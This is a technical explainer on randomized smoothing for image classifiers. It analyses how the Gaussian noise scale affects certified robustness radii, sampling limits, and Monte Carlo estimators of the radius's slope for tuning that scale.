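# Tuning the noise scale of a smoothed classifier to enlarge its certified radius: Monte Carlo gradients and search

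## Smoothed classifiers, certified radii and the noise scale

Randomized smoothing uses any classifier, typically a neural network that labels images, to build a second one whose answer provably cannot change as long as the input moves by less than a computable distance. The second classifier runs the original on many copies of the input with Gaussian noise added. Its main setting is the noise scale σ, the standard deviation of that noise. The guaranteed distance depends on σ, so tuning σ might increase it.

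Randomized smoothing defends against adversarial perturbations, which are small changes to an input chosen to make the classifier get it wrong. On a photograph, the change can be too slight for a person to notice. Researchers have proposed many defences, and other researchers have broken most of them, often quickly. The US standards institute NIST (2025) describes one study that circumvented 13 published defences, and it lists only three classes of defence that have held up: adversarial training, which adds attacked examples to the training data; formal verification, which proves properties of the network directly; and randomized smoothing. Adversarial training comes without a proof, and formal verification requires too much computation on large networks. Smoothing offers a proof and still works on large networks, but it reduces accuracy somewhat and requires a great deal of sampling.

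The size of a perturbation here means its ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all coordinates. On an ImageNet photograph, a perturbation of size 1.0 could change one pixel by the full 255 brightness levels, or 1,000 pixels by 8 levels each.

### The smoothing theorem

A smoothed classifier is built from an original model, called the base classifier. For an input x, it returns the class that the base classifier returns most often when independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ is added to each coordinate of x. The top-class probability, p, is the probability that the base classifier returns this class on a noisy copy of x. For example, if the base classifier labels 90% of the noisy copies of a picture "hummingbird", the smoothed classifier returns "hummingbird" and p is 0.9.

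Some stability follows at once from the construction. Move x a little and the cloud of noisy copies moves with it, but the old cloud and the new one overlap heavily, so the vote can shift only so far. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, worked out exactly how far. If the winning class has probability p and the runner-up has probability q, the smoothed classifier gives the same answer at every point closer to x than

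R = (σ/2) (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)).

Φ is the standard normal distribution function, so Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal draw falls below t. Its inverse Φ⁻¹ converts a probability back into a number of standard deviations. Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33, and the value grows without limit as the probability approaches 1. The theorem holds for any base classifier, regardless of its architecture or training.

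Most work uses a shorter formula. The runner-up cannot have more than the leftover probability 1 − p, and Φ⁻¹(1 − p) equals −Φ⁻¹(p), so R is at least

σ Φ⁻¹(p).

This is the exact radius, and it needs only one probability. Cohen and colleagues defend this shortcut by arguing that the remaining probability usually falls almost entirely on one rival class. When it is spread over several classes, the shortcut gives a smaller radius than the two-probability formula. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) points out that the two-probability formula can certify an input whose top class has less than half the votes. With p = 0.45 and q = 0.20, for example, it gives a radius of about 0.36σ, while the one-probability formula cannot certify the input. Such split votes are more common under heavy noise, so the shortcut loses the most at large σ.

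Why should the normal distribution function appear in a statement about arbitrary neural networks? Because the worst case is simple enough to write down. Fix a perturbation δ. The proof uses one fact about the base classifier, namely that it returns the top class with probability p on noisy copies of x, and the guarantee must hold for every classifier that fits this fact. The most damaging of them returns the top class in places where noise around x often lands and noise around x + δ seldom does. For two Gaussians with the same σ, the ratio of the second density to the first at a point depends only on how far the point lies in the direction of δ, and it rises steadily with that distance. The most damaging classifier therefore returns the top class everywhere up to a flat boundary perpendicular to δ and another class beyond it. Its top-class region is a half-space. (Statisticians will recognise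 the Neyman–Pearson lemma.)

What remains is arithmetic in one dimension. For the half-space to hold probability p, its boundary must lie σΦ⁻¹(p) away from x. Moving the centre of the noise a distance ‖δ‖ towards the boundary reduces the top class's probability to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ),

and this stays above one half exactly when ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p).

Nobody can improve on this radius without further knowledge of the base classifier, since the half-space classifier changes its answer just beyond it. For a particular network, the true distance to the nearest change of answer may be much larger. Cohen and colleagues construct a one-dimensional example in which the smoothed classifier never changes its answer, yet the theorem certifies a radius arbitrarily close to zero. *MACER* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2020) calls the true distance the robust radius. Tuning σ to enlarge the exact radius therefore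 increases the robustness one can prove, but does not necessarily move the nearest successful attack further away.

### From samples to a certified radius

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling. Later work has mostly kept their procedure, which takes an input, a noise scale and a permitted failure probability α, usually 0.001, and runs as follows.

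1. Draw 100 noisy copies of the input, run the base classifier on each, and note the most frequent class. This is the candidate.
2. Draw 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count how many the base classifier assigns to the candidate.
3. From the count, compute a lower bound on p that is correct with probability at least 1 − α.
4. If the bound is at most one half, abstain. Otherwise return the candidate and the certified radius, which is σΦ⁻¹ of the bound.

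The second step draws fresh samples because the class that wins the first vote has often won partly by luck, and counting the same votes again would bias the estimate of p upward. With separate samples, a wrong guess in the first step does little harm, because the wrong class will rarely win a provable majority of the 100,000 samples and the procedure usually abstains.

The lower bound in the third step is the Clopper–Pearson bound from 1934. If the classifier assigns k of n copies to the candidate class, the bound is the value of p at which the chance of seeing k or more equals α. Lower values of p are ruled out because they make a count that high too unlikely. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) gives the equivalent form that software uses, the α-quantile of a Beta distribution with parameters k and n − k + 1.

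If σ = 0.5 and 90,000 of the 100,000 copies go to the candidate, the observed share is 0.9 but the bound is about 0.8970. Φ⁻¹(0.8970) is about 1.265, so the certified radius is 0.5 × 1.265, or about 0.632. If p were known to equal 0.9, the radius would be 0.641, so the uncertainty reduces it only slightly here. The reduction is larger with fewer samples. With 900 out of 1,000, the share is the same, but the bound falls to about 0.867 and the radius to about 0.56. If only 50,400 of the 100,000 copies go to the candidate, the bound is about 0.499 and the procedure abstains, even though the candidate got a majority.

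Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, shows that Clopper–Pearson is the tightest possible bound without extra randomness. It is still somewhat cautious because a count can take only n + 1 values, so the bound cannot fail with probability exactly α at every p. Voráček removes this caution by adding a random draw to the calculation, which gives slightly larger radii, mostly for inputs with p close to 1.

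The confidence level describes the certification procedure, which returns too large a radius with probability at most 0.001 each time it is run on an input, provided the sample size is fixed beforehand. Someone disappointed by the result from 100,000 samples cannot draw more and recompute the bound at the same confidence level, because, as Voráček notes, the first attempt has already used up the permitted failure probability.

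Certification is slow. In 2019, certifying one image on one graphics card took Cohen and colleagues 15 seconds for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images, and 110 seconds for ImageNet. Predicting a class with the smoothed classifier, without certifying a radius, needs only about 100 samples and took them 0.15 seconds. *RRISE* (2026) puts the time to certify 50,000 ImageNet images at over 1,500 GPU-hours. Any method that tunes σ by computing certified radii at several noise scales multiplies the certification time, unless it can use rougher estimates during tuning.

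### One noise scale for every input

To judge a smoothed classifier on a whole test set, researchers report its certified accuracy at a radius r: the share of test inputs that it classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least r. At r = 0 this is simply the share that it gets right without abstaining. (A few of the certificates may be wrong, since each can fail with probability 0.001. Cohen and colleagues corrected for this on 500 ImageNet images and the curve hardly moved.)

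Their CIFAR-10 results, in per cent, show the effect of σ. Each column is for a network trained on images with noise of that scale.

| Radius r | σ = 0.12 | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.50 | σ = 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83 | 77 | 66 | 47 |
| 0.25 | 60 | 61 | 55 | 41 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 42 | 43 | 34 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 25 | 32 | 28 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 22 | 22 |
| 1.25 | 0 | 0 | 14 | 17 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 14 |

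When the noise is small, the image stays recognizable and the base classifier is usually right, but σ multiplies the whole radius, so the radius stays small too. With 100,000 samples, even a unanimous vote certifies a radius of only about 3.8σ, which explains the zeros under the two smallest noise scales regardless of the data. A larger σ raises that limit but destroys much of what distinguishes one class from another. Raising σ from 0.25 to 1.00 lowers accuracy on unperturbed images by 30 percentage points and certifies 14% of them at radius 1.5.

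Both the certification noise and the network vary across the table. Training with noise is hard to avoid in this design, because a network trained only on clean images tends to fail on noisy ones, and Lin and colleagues find that its certified accuracy drops sharply. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) gives a cleaner comparison by placing a pretrained denoiser in front of a pretrained image classifier and varying only σ. On CIFAR-10, accuracy at radius 0 was 86.6% at σ = 0.25, 73.5% at σ = 0.5 and 48.0% at σ = 1.0. At radius 0.75, σ = 0.5 gave the highest accuracy, 38.2%, compared with 35.3% at σ = 0.25 and 25.2% at σ = 1.0. At radius 1.75, only σ = 1.0 certified any images (7.3%). The trade-off therefore comes from the noise scale itself and would remain even if training required no compute.

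The average certified radius (ACR) is the mean certified radius over the test set, with misclassified inputs counted as zero. It equals the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius, so it summarizes the whole curve in one number. Zhai and colleagues measured it for Cohen's CIFAR-10 networks and found 0.416 at σ = 0.25, 0.491 at 0.50 and 0.458 at 1.00. Someone choosing one σ for the dataset by ACR would pick 0.50, where ordinary accuracy is ten percentage points lower than at 0.25.

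Average certified radius (ACR) has a serious flaw. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, show that it disproportionately rewards progress on easy inputs, because Φ⁻¹ rises steeply near 1. At σ = 1, raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 adds about 0.7 to the radius, as much as raising it from 0 to 0.76. The ranking of two classifiers can also depend on the number of samples. In their example, with two equally common classes and σ = 1, one classifier ignores the input and always predicts the same class, while the other is right on 90% of the noisy copies of every input. The first has the higher ACR with 50 samples per input (0.565 against 0.544) and with 200, but the second has the higher ACR with 100. Choosing a noise scale to maximise ACR also favours easy inputs, so any comparison should report certified accuracy at several radii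 alongside ACR.

One way to avoid the compromise is to vary σ between inputs. Sun, Mao and Vechev held their denoiser and classifier fixed, plotted the certified radius against σ for individual CIFAR-10 images, and found that the best σ differs widely from one image to the next. The theorem holds for every positive σ, so σ can be chosen to give the largest radius at each input, provided that a perturbed version of the input would get the same σ. The original method used a single σ for all inputs.

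Tuning σ to enlarge the certified radius means maximising σΦ⁻¹(p), where p itself depends on σ. Increasing σ usually lowers Φ⁻¹(p). For a neural network, no formula gives the size of this change, which can be estimated only by sampling at one noise scale at a time. Can σ still be chosen by maximising the radius, and if so, is it better to use gradient ascent with estimated gradients or to search among candidate values?

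## The certified radius as a function of the noise scale

For a fixed input and base classifier, the top-class probability is a function p(σ) of the noise scale σ, and the certified radius is σΦ⁻¹(p(σ)). The difficulty of finding the largest radius depends on the shape of the curve of radius against σ. A search can climb a single peak, but it gains nothing on a flat curve and can get stuck on the lower of two peaks.

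### The slope of the curve

The base classifier's answer jumps from one class to another at a decision boundary, yet p(σ) has a derivative at every positive σ, because averaging over Gaussian noise smooths out the jumps. The product rule and the chain rule give the slope of the exact radius:

R′(σ) = Φ⁻¹(p) + σ p′(σ) / φ(Φ⁻¹(p)),

where φ is the standard normal density. Φ⁻¹(p) is the direct gain from more noise, the amount each extra unit of σ would add if the vote stayed the same. The vote usually does not stay the same. More noise usually makes p′ negative, and the remaining term is then the price of the lost agreement.

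The radius rises wherever a 1% increase in σ lowers Φ⁻¹(p) by less than 1%. For example, if p = 0.9 at σ = 0.50, raising σ to 0.51 still increases the radius as long as fewer than about 450 of every 100,000 noisy copies stop going to the top class. The limit is about 124 at p = 0.99 and about 21 at p = 0.999. Each lost copy reduces the radius far more when p is close to 1, because φ(Φ⁻¹(p)) is small there. Kung and Chen (2024), in *Towards Large Certified Radius in Randomized Smoothing using Quasiconcave Optimization*, write the same condition as a bound on the derivative of Φ⁻¹(p).

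The sign of p′ has a physical reading. Picture the input space as a block of metal, with temperature 1 wherever the base classifier returns the top class and 0 everywhere else, and let the heat spread. After a time σ² the temperature at x equals p(σ), because heat spreads by exactly the Gaussian averaging that smoothing performs. Campbell, Finlay and Oberman (2020), in *Adversarial Boot Camp*, use this equivalence to train a network that imitates its own Gaussian average. They let the heat flow for one unit of time at a rate set by σ. Measuring time as σ² instead, and applying the chain rule, gives

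p′(σ) = σ Δp.

Δp is the Laplacian, the sum of the second derivatives of p over all input coordinates (3,072 of them for a CIFAR-10 image). Its sign depends on how p at x compares with the average of p over a tiny sphere around x. If p is higher at x than that average, Δp is negative and more noise lowers p. If p is lower at x, more noise raises p, so the radius grows through both the larger noise scale and the larger p.

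One can also write the slope in terms of the radius alone. Substituting p = Φ(R/σ) into the heat equation and rearranging gives

R′(σ) = Φ⁻¹(p) (1 − ‖∇R‖²) + σ ΔR,

where ∇R and ΔR are the gradient and the Laplacian of the exact radius as the input moves. The proof behind the dual smoothing method of Sun and colleagues rests on a known fact about R, that it never changes faster than the input moves, so ‖∇R‖ is at most 1. For a class with a majority, then, the product in front cannot be negative. The exact radius can fall as σ grows only at an input whose radius exceeds the average radius of its immediate neighbours.

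### A flat boundary and the sample ceiling

In the simplest case, the base classifier has one flat boundary and the input lies at distance m from it, on the correct side. Only the noise component perpendicular to the boundary matters, and that component is σ times a standard normal draw, so p = Φ(m/σ). The exact radius is σ · m/σ = m for every σ, so tuning σ cannot enlarge it. In the slope formula, the gain and the loss are both m/σ. Cohen and colleagues prove that the radius equals the true distance to the boundary for every two-class linear classifier.

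The certified radius for the same input does vary with σ, because a finite sample can never prove that p is close enough to 1. The best possible outcome is that all n samples agree. The Clopper–Pearson bound is then the value of p at which n agreeing votes have probability α, which means pⁿ = α. So the bound is α^(1/n), and no input can get a certified radius above

σ Φ⁻¹(α^(1/n)).

The number of samples limits the radius that can be certified, even when the base classifier returns the same class for every sample. With α = 0.001, this sample ceiling is 2.21σ for 500 samples, 3.20σ for 10,000, 3.81σ for 100,000 and 4.35σ for a million. Taking ten times as many samples raises the ceiling by about half a σ. Certifying a radius of 4σ takes at least about 218,000 samples.

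Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2022) plot the certified radius against σ for an input at distance 1 from a flat boundary. The exact radius is the same at every σ, but the radius estimated from 100,000 samples has a peak. It is about 0.76 at σ = 0.2, where the number of samples caps it, rises to about 0.99 near σ = 0.6, and then falls slowly to 0.94 at σ = 5 and 0.88 at σ = 10. The decline also comes from sampling. When σ is large, p is close to one half and the uncertainty in Φ⁻¹(p) settles at about 0.012, which the radius formula multiplies by σ.

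The ceiling that caused the zeros in the earlier CIFAR-10 table also makes certified-accuracy plots drop suddenly after a gentle decline. On ImageNet, with σ = 0.5 and 10,000 samples, Sun and colleagues certify 34.8% of images at radius 1.5 and none at 2.0. The ceiling there is 1.60, so all of those images have certified radii between 1.5 and 1.6, however large their exact radii are. Súkeník and colleagues call these drops waterfalls. A larger σ moves the drop to a larger radius, which is one reason tuning can raise certified radii even when exact radii barely change.

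### An interval, a sliver, and both together

Now let the base classifier return the right class only between −1 and 1, in one dimension, with the input at 0. Noise can push the input past either end of the interval, so p = 2Φ(1/σ) − 1. The table gives the exact radius and the radius one would typically certify. The latter uses the expected number of dissenting votes, rounded to a whole number.

| σ | Exact radius | Certified, 100,000 samples | Certified, 500 samples |
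|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.44 |
| 0.25 | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.55 |
| 0.30 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.66 |
| 0.35 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.29 |

The exact radius falls steadily as σ grows, from close to 1 for tiny σ to zero at σ = 1.48, where the interval no longer contains half of the noise. The best σ by that measure is therefore as small as possible. The certified radius peaks near σ = 0.3 with 100,000 samples and near 0.4 with 500, so the best σ depends on the sample budget. A search that compared noise scales using 500 samples each would settle near 0.4, where full certification would give a radius of 0.88 instead of 0.91. The loss is small in this example, but it is systematic because a search with too few samples selects too large a σ.

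Smoothing harms closed-in regions much more in high dimensions, because noise in d coordinates has a typical length of σ√d. Súkeník and colleagues restate a theorem by Mohapatra and colleagues about a class whose whole region fits inside a ball of radius ρ. With K classes, the smoothed classifier never returns that class once σ reaches ρ√(K/d). For CIFAR-10, with 10 classes and 3,072 coordinates, this threshold is about 0.057ρ.

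A sliver of the wrong class has the opposite effect. If the input stays at 0 and the base classifier is wrong only between 0.2 and 0.3, the exact radius at σ = 0.1 is 0.20. With so little noise, the errors come mostly from noisy copies that land just past the near edge of the sliver, so the radius is almost the same as if everything beyond 0.2 were the wrong class. As σ grows, most copies land beyond the sliver or on the other side of the input, and the exact radius rises steadily, to 0.33 at σ = 0.25, 0.74 at 0.5 and 1.77 at 1. The smoothed classifier never returns the wrong class for any input once σ exceeds about 0.074, so the radius at σ = 0.1 is small because the theorem is conservative, not because an adversarial example is nearby.

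If the two shapes are combined, with the sliver still in place and the correct class ending at −3 and 3, the exact radius rises from 0.20 at σ = 0.1 to about 2.2 at σ = 1.5, then falls to 1.7 at σ = 2.5. This peak is a property of the classifier itself. A neural network's decision regions plausibly look more like this than like a clean interval, with small pockets of error close to an image and large regions of other classes further away, though nobody can draw the regions of a real network to check.

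So a peak at some middle value of σ can come from the sampling, from the classifier or from both. Taking more samples shifts a peak caused by the ceiling towards smaller σ, but makes almost no difference to one caused by the classifier's regions. As σ shrinks to zero, the exact radius approaches the distance to the nearest region of another class (1 for the interval, 0.2 for the sliver), whereas the certified radius always follows the ceiling to zero. Kung and Chen explain the usual shape by saying that p stays near 1 while σ is small, so the radius grows with σ, and that the noise then reaches other classes, which reduces the radius. This explanation fits the certified radius, which is what they measure, but the exact radius need not rise at first.

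### How much the best noise scale varies

Measured curves differ a good deal from image to image. Chen, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Insta-RS*, plot three of them for CIFAR-10 images and a network trained at σ = 1.00. For one image, the certified radius keeps growing as σ rises from 0.25 to 1.00. For another, it peaks at about σ = 0.85. The network classifies the third correctly only below about σ = 0.6, and the best σ for that image is 0.25. The researchers attribute the differences to distance from the decision boundary, since an image far from the boundary can tolerate heavier noise than one near it.

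Sun and colleagues found that the best values of σ on CIFAR-10 are widely spread and usually skewed. The skew was large enough that they gave extra weight to images with rare values when they trained a second network to predict the best σ. They use the spread to criticise an earlier method that always takes the largest σ at which an image still gets a certificate. When the certified radius peaks at a smaller σ, that method picks a value that is too large.

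The best σ depends partly on the class. Kung and Chen averaged it within each CIFAR-10 class for a network trained at σ = 0.5. Cats, deer and birds had the lowest averages, at 0.36 to 0.37, while trucks averaged 0.61 and cars 0.84, with a wide spread of 0.41 among the cars. They suggest that cars may occupy an unbounded region, which would let the radius keep growing with σ as it does in the sliver example, but the evidence for this is thin. According to Súkeník and colleagues, Mohapatra and colleagues found that smoothing at σ = 1 leaves ships with 68% accuracy and cats with 22%, and explained this by ships lying in regions that expand with noise. If this were the only factor, ships should have a large best σ, but Kung and Chen's average for them is only 0.42. The two groups used different networks, so their results are only loosely comparable.

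Even a single σ for the whole dataset does not have to match the one used in training. Chen and colleagues measured the average certified radius of three published CIFAR-10 networks on 500 test images at 16 noise scales.

| Network | Training σ | σ with the largest average radius |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues' | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| MACER | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Adversarially trained (SmoothAdv) | 1.00 | 0.97 |

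All three networks did best with σ slightly below their training noise, but the effect is minor. In an appendix, Chen and colleagues describe the differences for the first two networks as very small, and their own search returned the training σ for both. Tuning a single σ for all inputs therefore gains little on these networks, and most of the possible improvement comes from adapting σ to each input.

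When σ is too large for an input, the top class no longer has a provable majority and the certified radius falls to zero. Súkeník and colleagues counted how often this happens for the CIFAR-10 networks of the original method, each tested at the noise level used to train it. Between σ = 0.12 and σ = 1.00, abstentions rose from 3.8% to 29% of the test images, while wrong answers rose from 14.8% to 23.8%. Abstentions therefore account for much of the accuracy lost at high noise, and a smaller σ might restore a certificate for some of these images.

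### One peak or several

A curve is concave if its slope never increases from left to right, so it bends downwards throughout. It is quasiconcave if it never falls before its maximum and never rises after it. Every concave curve is quasiconcave, but a quasiconcave curve may bend upwards or downwards on either side of its peak. Standard convergence proofs for gradient ascent assume concavity. Bisection uses the sign of the slope to determine on which side the peak lies, and strict quasiconcavity, which rules out flat stretches, is enough for this.

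Kung and Chen tested both properties on four networks, using images that the standard procedure could certify. For each image, they found the best σ by grid search, then measured the curve at about 20 noise scales, using 100,000 samples at each scale. They checked the sign of the second derivative for concavity and the sign of the slope on either side of the peak for quasiconcavity.

| Dataset | Training σ | Concave | Quasiconcave |
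|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 16% | 97% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 6.7% | 98.2% |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0% | 93.0% |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0% | 90.5% |

The samples were small, with 164 images for the CIFAR-10 network trained at 0.25 and 210 for ImageNet. Only three of that CIFAR-10 network's curves failed the quasiconcavity test. Kung and Chen attribute the higher failure rate on ImageNet to its larger number of classes and dimensions, which make the decision boundaries more intricate. In their introduction, they report that quasiconcavity holds for about 99% of data points. That figure is close to a different statistic in their appendix, the share of tested noise scales at which the slope had the right sign. Averaged over all images, including the failures, this share was 99.77% on CIFAR-10 and 99.11% on ImageNet. The share of images whose whole curve passed is lower, as the table shows.

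Kung and Chen present the shares in the table as upper bounds, since a curve that passes at the tested scales may fail between them. The tests also covered a limited range, for instance 0.15 to 0.50 for the CIFAR-10 network trained at 0.25, and would miss a second peak outside it. But sampling error can make the shares too low, and they do not allow for it. At σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, a radius measured from 100,000 samples has a standard error of about 0.0014. Many of the tested scales are only 0.01 apart, and a second derivative computed from such close neighbours can come out positive by chance on a concave curve. The very low concavity figures may therefore overstate how often concavity fails. The slope test is less sensitive to this error because it compares radii at points 0.1 apart. Sampling error probably does not explain the large gap between the two columns, though it may have affected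 the exact percentages.

Quasiconcavity has been observed in the radius curves of these networks, but it does not hold for all classifiers. Suppose the input is again at 0 and the base classifier is wrong when the distance from 0 is between 1 and 3, and right everywhere else. The exact radius is 0.85 at σ = 0.5, falls to 0.08 at σ = 2 because much of the noise lands where the classifier is wrong, then rises to 2.7 at σ = 5 as most of the noise passes beyond that region. A search that started at small σ and followed the slope would never find the larger radius.

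A change in the winning class can also produce a second peak. At each σ, the radius is computed for the class that wins the vote. If heavy noise changes the winner, the radius falls to zero around the tie and grows again for the new class. Chen and colleagues point out that the new class may be wrong, in which case a larger σ yields a large certified radius around an incorrect answer. They call this a "stubborn misclassification". The true label is unknown when the classifier is in use, so a search based only on the size of the radius has no way to avoid this error.

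## Estimating the slope from random samples

The slope of the exact radius, Φ⁻¹(p) + σp′/φ(Φ⁻¹(p)), contains two unknowns, p and the rate at which it changes with the noise scale, p′. Counting votes at one noise scale estimates p but not p′. One can estimate p′ by weighting each vote by the length of its noise vector, by differentiating through the network, or by measuring the radius at two noise scales and taking the difference. These methods differ greatly in accuracy.

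A noisy copy of the input x is x + σε, where ε is a vector of d independent standard normal draws. For CIFAR-10, d is 3,072.

### Weighting votes by the length of the noise

The top-class probability is the average, over the noise, of a function that equals 1 where the base classifier returns the top class and 0 elsewhere. A change in σ leaves this function alone and alters only the density of the noise, so it is enough to differentiate the density. The log density of a noise vector z is −d log σ − ‖z‖²/(2σ²) plus a constant. Its derivative with respect to σ is ‖z‖²/σ³ − d/σ, or (‖ε‖² − d)/σ if one writes z as σε. The derivative of a density is the density times the derivative of its logarithm, so

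p′(σ) = E[1{A} · (‖ε‖² − d)/σ].

E is the average over the noise, and 1{A} is 1 if the base classifier assigns x + σε to the top class and 0 otherwise. Replacing E with the mean over n samples gives the score-function estimator.

The squared length ‖ε‖² is d on average. Noise vectors with a larger squared length get a positive weight and those with a smaller one get a negative weight, so the estimate is positive if the top class does better among the long vectors than among the short ones. Dividing the estimate by σ gives an estimate of Δp, the Laplacian in the heat equation.

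The estimator is unbiased and needs only the base classifier's outputs, so it works for hard decisions. Mohamed, Rosca and colleagues (2019), in *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning*, trace it to several groups in the 1960s, one of which was designing nuclear reactors. In reinforcement learning it is called REINFORCE. *Extending Pathwise Gradients to Discrete Random Variables via Finite-Order Relaxation* (2026) describes it as very general but prone to high variance.

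The estimate of p′ has very high variance for an image classifier. The variance of ‖ε‖² is 2d, so the weights have standard deviation √(2d)/σ, which is about 314 for CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.25. With 500 samples, the standard error of the estimated p′ is about 14. If p is 0.99 at that noise scale, the radius curve is level when p′ is about −0.25, which is much smaller in magnitude than the standard error.

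Most of this error is avoidable. Suppose the base classifier returns the top class for every noisy copy, so that p′ is zero. The estimator then returns the mean of 500 random weights, which still has a standard deviation of 14. The remedy is to subtract a constant b, called a baseline, from every vote:

p′(σ) = E[(1{A} − b) · (‖ε‖² − d)/σ].

The weights average zero, so subtracting b does not change the expected value. With b = 1, the estimate in the unanimous case is exactly zero. A baseline equal to p multiplies the variance by about 1 − p, and b = 1 does almost as well when p is close to 1. At p = 0.99, the standard error falls from 14 to 1.4. Estimating the baseline from the same samples introduces a bias, which Mohamed and colleagues describe as usually small, and fixing b = 1 avoids that bias.

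The remaining variance is harder to remove. With b = 1, copies assigned to the top class drop out of the sum, so the estimate depends only on the noise vectors of copies assigned to other classes. When p is 0.99, about five of 500 copies are in this group. At the top of the radius curve in this example, the group's noise vectors have an average squared length ‖ε‖² of about 3,078, compared with 3,072 for all copies. Individual squared lengths have a standard deviation of 78, so the mean of five has a standard error of 35. Detecting a difference of 6 at two standard errors would take about 640 copies from this group, or 64,000 samples in total.

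The estimate gets noisier as the number of coordinates grows, because the weight contains a term for every coordinate of the image, and those that make no difference to the classifier contribute only noise. Mohamed and colleagues show this with a function that adds up the coordinates. Its average does not depend on σ, yet the variance of the estimated derivative grows with the square of the number of coordinates, d. A vote is bounded between 0 and 1, so here the variance grows only in proportion to d, as does the number of samples needed for a given accuracy. ImageNet photographs, with 150,528 coordinates, need 49 times as many samples as CIFAR-10 images.

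In *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing*, Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2020) met the same obstacle when estimating a related quantity, the gradient of p with respect to the input. They wanted this gradient because a certificate that uses it along with p covers a larger region than one that uses p alone. Their estimator has the same form, with each vote multiplied by its noise vector and divided by σ². They found that the number of samples needed for a useful estimate grows linearly with the input dimension, reaching about 10 billion for CIFAR-10 and nearly a trillion for ImageNet.

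They avoided this by estimating only the length of the gradient, which is enough for some of their certificates. They averaged the weighted noise vectors separately over two independent sets of samples, and the dot product of the two averages is an unbiased estimate of the squared length. They also subtracted one half from each vote as a baseline. This took 200,000 samples per image on CIFAR-10 and 1.25 million on ImageNet. Even so, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2022) say in *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* that the gain from using the gradient's magnitude is marginal in practice for the number of samples it takes. The slope in σ is a single number, so estimating it does not need billions of samples, but it has no comparable shortcut because its sign matters as well as its size.

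### Reusing samples at another noise scale

Since the density of the noise is known exactly, it is tempting to run the network once, at a single noise scale, and reweight the votes to get p at every other scale. The whole radius curve would then cost no more than one point on it. To estimate p at σ′ from samples drawn at σ, one multiplies each vote by the ratio of the two densities at its noise vector,

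(σ/σ′)^d · exp(½‖ε‖² (1 − σ²/σ′²)).

These ratios average exactly 1, but in high dimensions nearly all of them are close to zero and a very few are huge. Mohamed and colleagues derive the score-function estimator as the limit of this reweighting as the two distributions approach each other. They identify the skewed ratios as one source of the estimator's variance.

In many dimensions, Gaussian noise almost always lands in a thin shell of radius σ√d, because the relative spread of ‖ε‖ is only 1/√(2d), about 1.3% for CIFAR-10. Noise vectors have length 13.9 ± 0.18 at σ = 0.25 and 16.6 at σ = 0.30. In practice, samples from the first shell never reach the second, so they carry practically no information about how the classifier votes there.

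A standard measure of the loss is the effective number of samples, which is n divided by the average squared weight. For small changes, the average squared weight is about exp(2dδ²), where δ is the relative change in σ. When δ is 1/√(2d), this equals e, so the effective number is roughly a third of n. With 500 samples drawn at σ = 0.25, changing σ by 1.3% leaves an effective number of about 180, and changing it by 2% leaves about 40. At 5%, the average squared weight is about 11 million, and the samples are no longer usable. On ImageNet, a change of 0.18% is enough to reduce the effective number to a third of n.

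Tuning ranges are far wider than this. The best noise scales that Kung and Chen found for CIFAR-10 classes differ by more than a factor of two. A search therefore has to run a new set of noisy copies through the network for each noise scale it tries.

### Differentiating through the classifier

The pathwise estimator keeps the distribution of ε fixed and treats σ as part of the input to the classifier. Let s be the soft score, the softmax probability that the network gives to the top class. The average soft score is E[s(x + σε)], and the chain rule gives its derivative:

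d/dσ E[s(x + σε)] = E[⟨∇s(x + σε), ε⟩].

∇s is the gradient of the soft score with respect to the image, and the angle brackets denote the dot product. Each sample requires a backward pass through the network as well as a forward one, but coordinates that don't affect the classifier have zero gradient and add nothing to the dot product. According to results collected by Mohamed and colleagues, if a function's rate of change is bounded by L, the variance of the estimate is at most of order L², regardless of d. This is why Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues (2020), in *Data-Dependent Randomized Smoothing*, rejected the score-function form as too noisy and used the pathwise form for their gradient ascent.

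The method fails completely for hard decisions. The function 1{A} is constant on either side of a decision boundary, so its gradient is zero everywhere except on the boundary itself, where a random sample lands with probability zero. The estimator returns exactly zero for any number of samples. The true slope is not zero. For a flat boundary at distance m, p = Φ(m/σ), so

p′(σ) = −(m/σ²) φ(m/σ),

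which is −0.25 at m = 0.58 and σ = 0.25. More noise lowers p because a few copies cross the boundary, and no gradient taken at an individual copy records the crossing. (The derivation moves the derivative inside the average, and this step is invalid for a function that jumps.) The slope formula would then retain only its first term, Φ⁻¹(p), which is positive for any certifiable input. Gradient ascent on hard decisions would increase σ without end.

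Replacing votes with soft scores makes the gradient usable, but changes what the ascent maximises. If the network gives the top class a softmax probability of 0.6 on every noisy copy, the vote is unanimous and p is 1, but the average soft score is 0.6. Alfarra and colleagues state the smoothing theorem for average soft scores, so a radius computed from them is meaningful. However, it belongs to a different smoothed classifier from the one that counts votes, and the two radii may peak at different values of σ.

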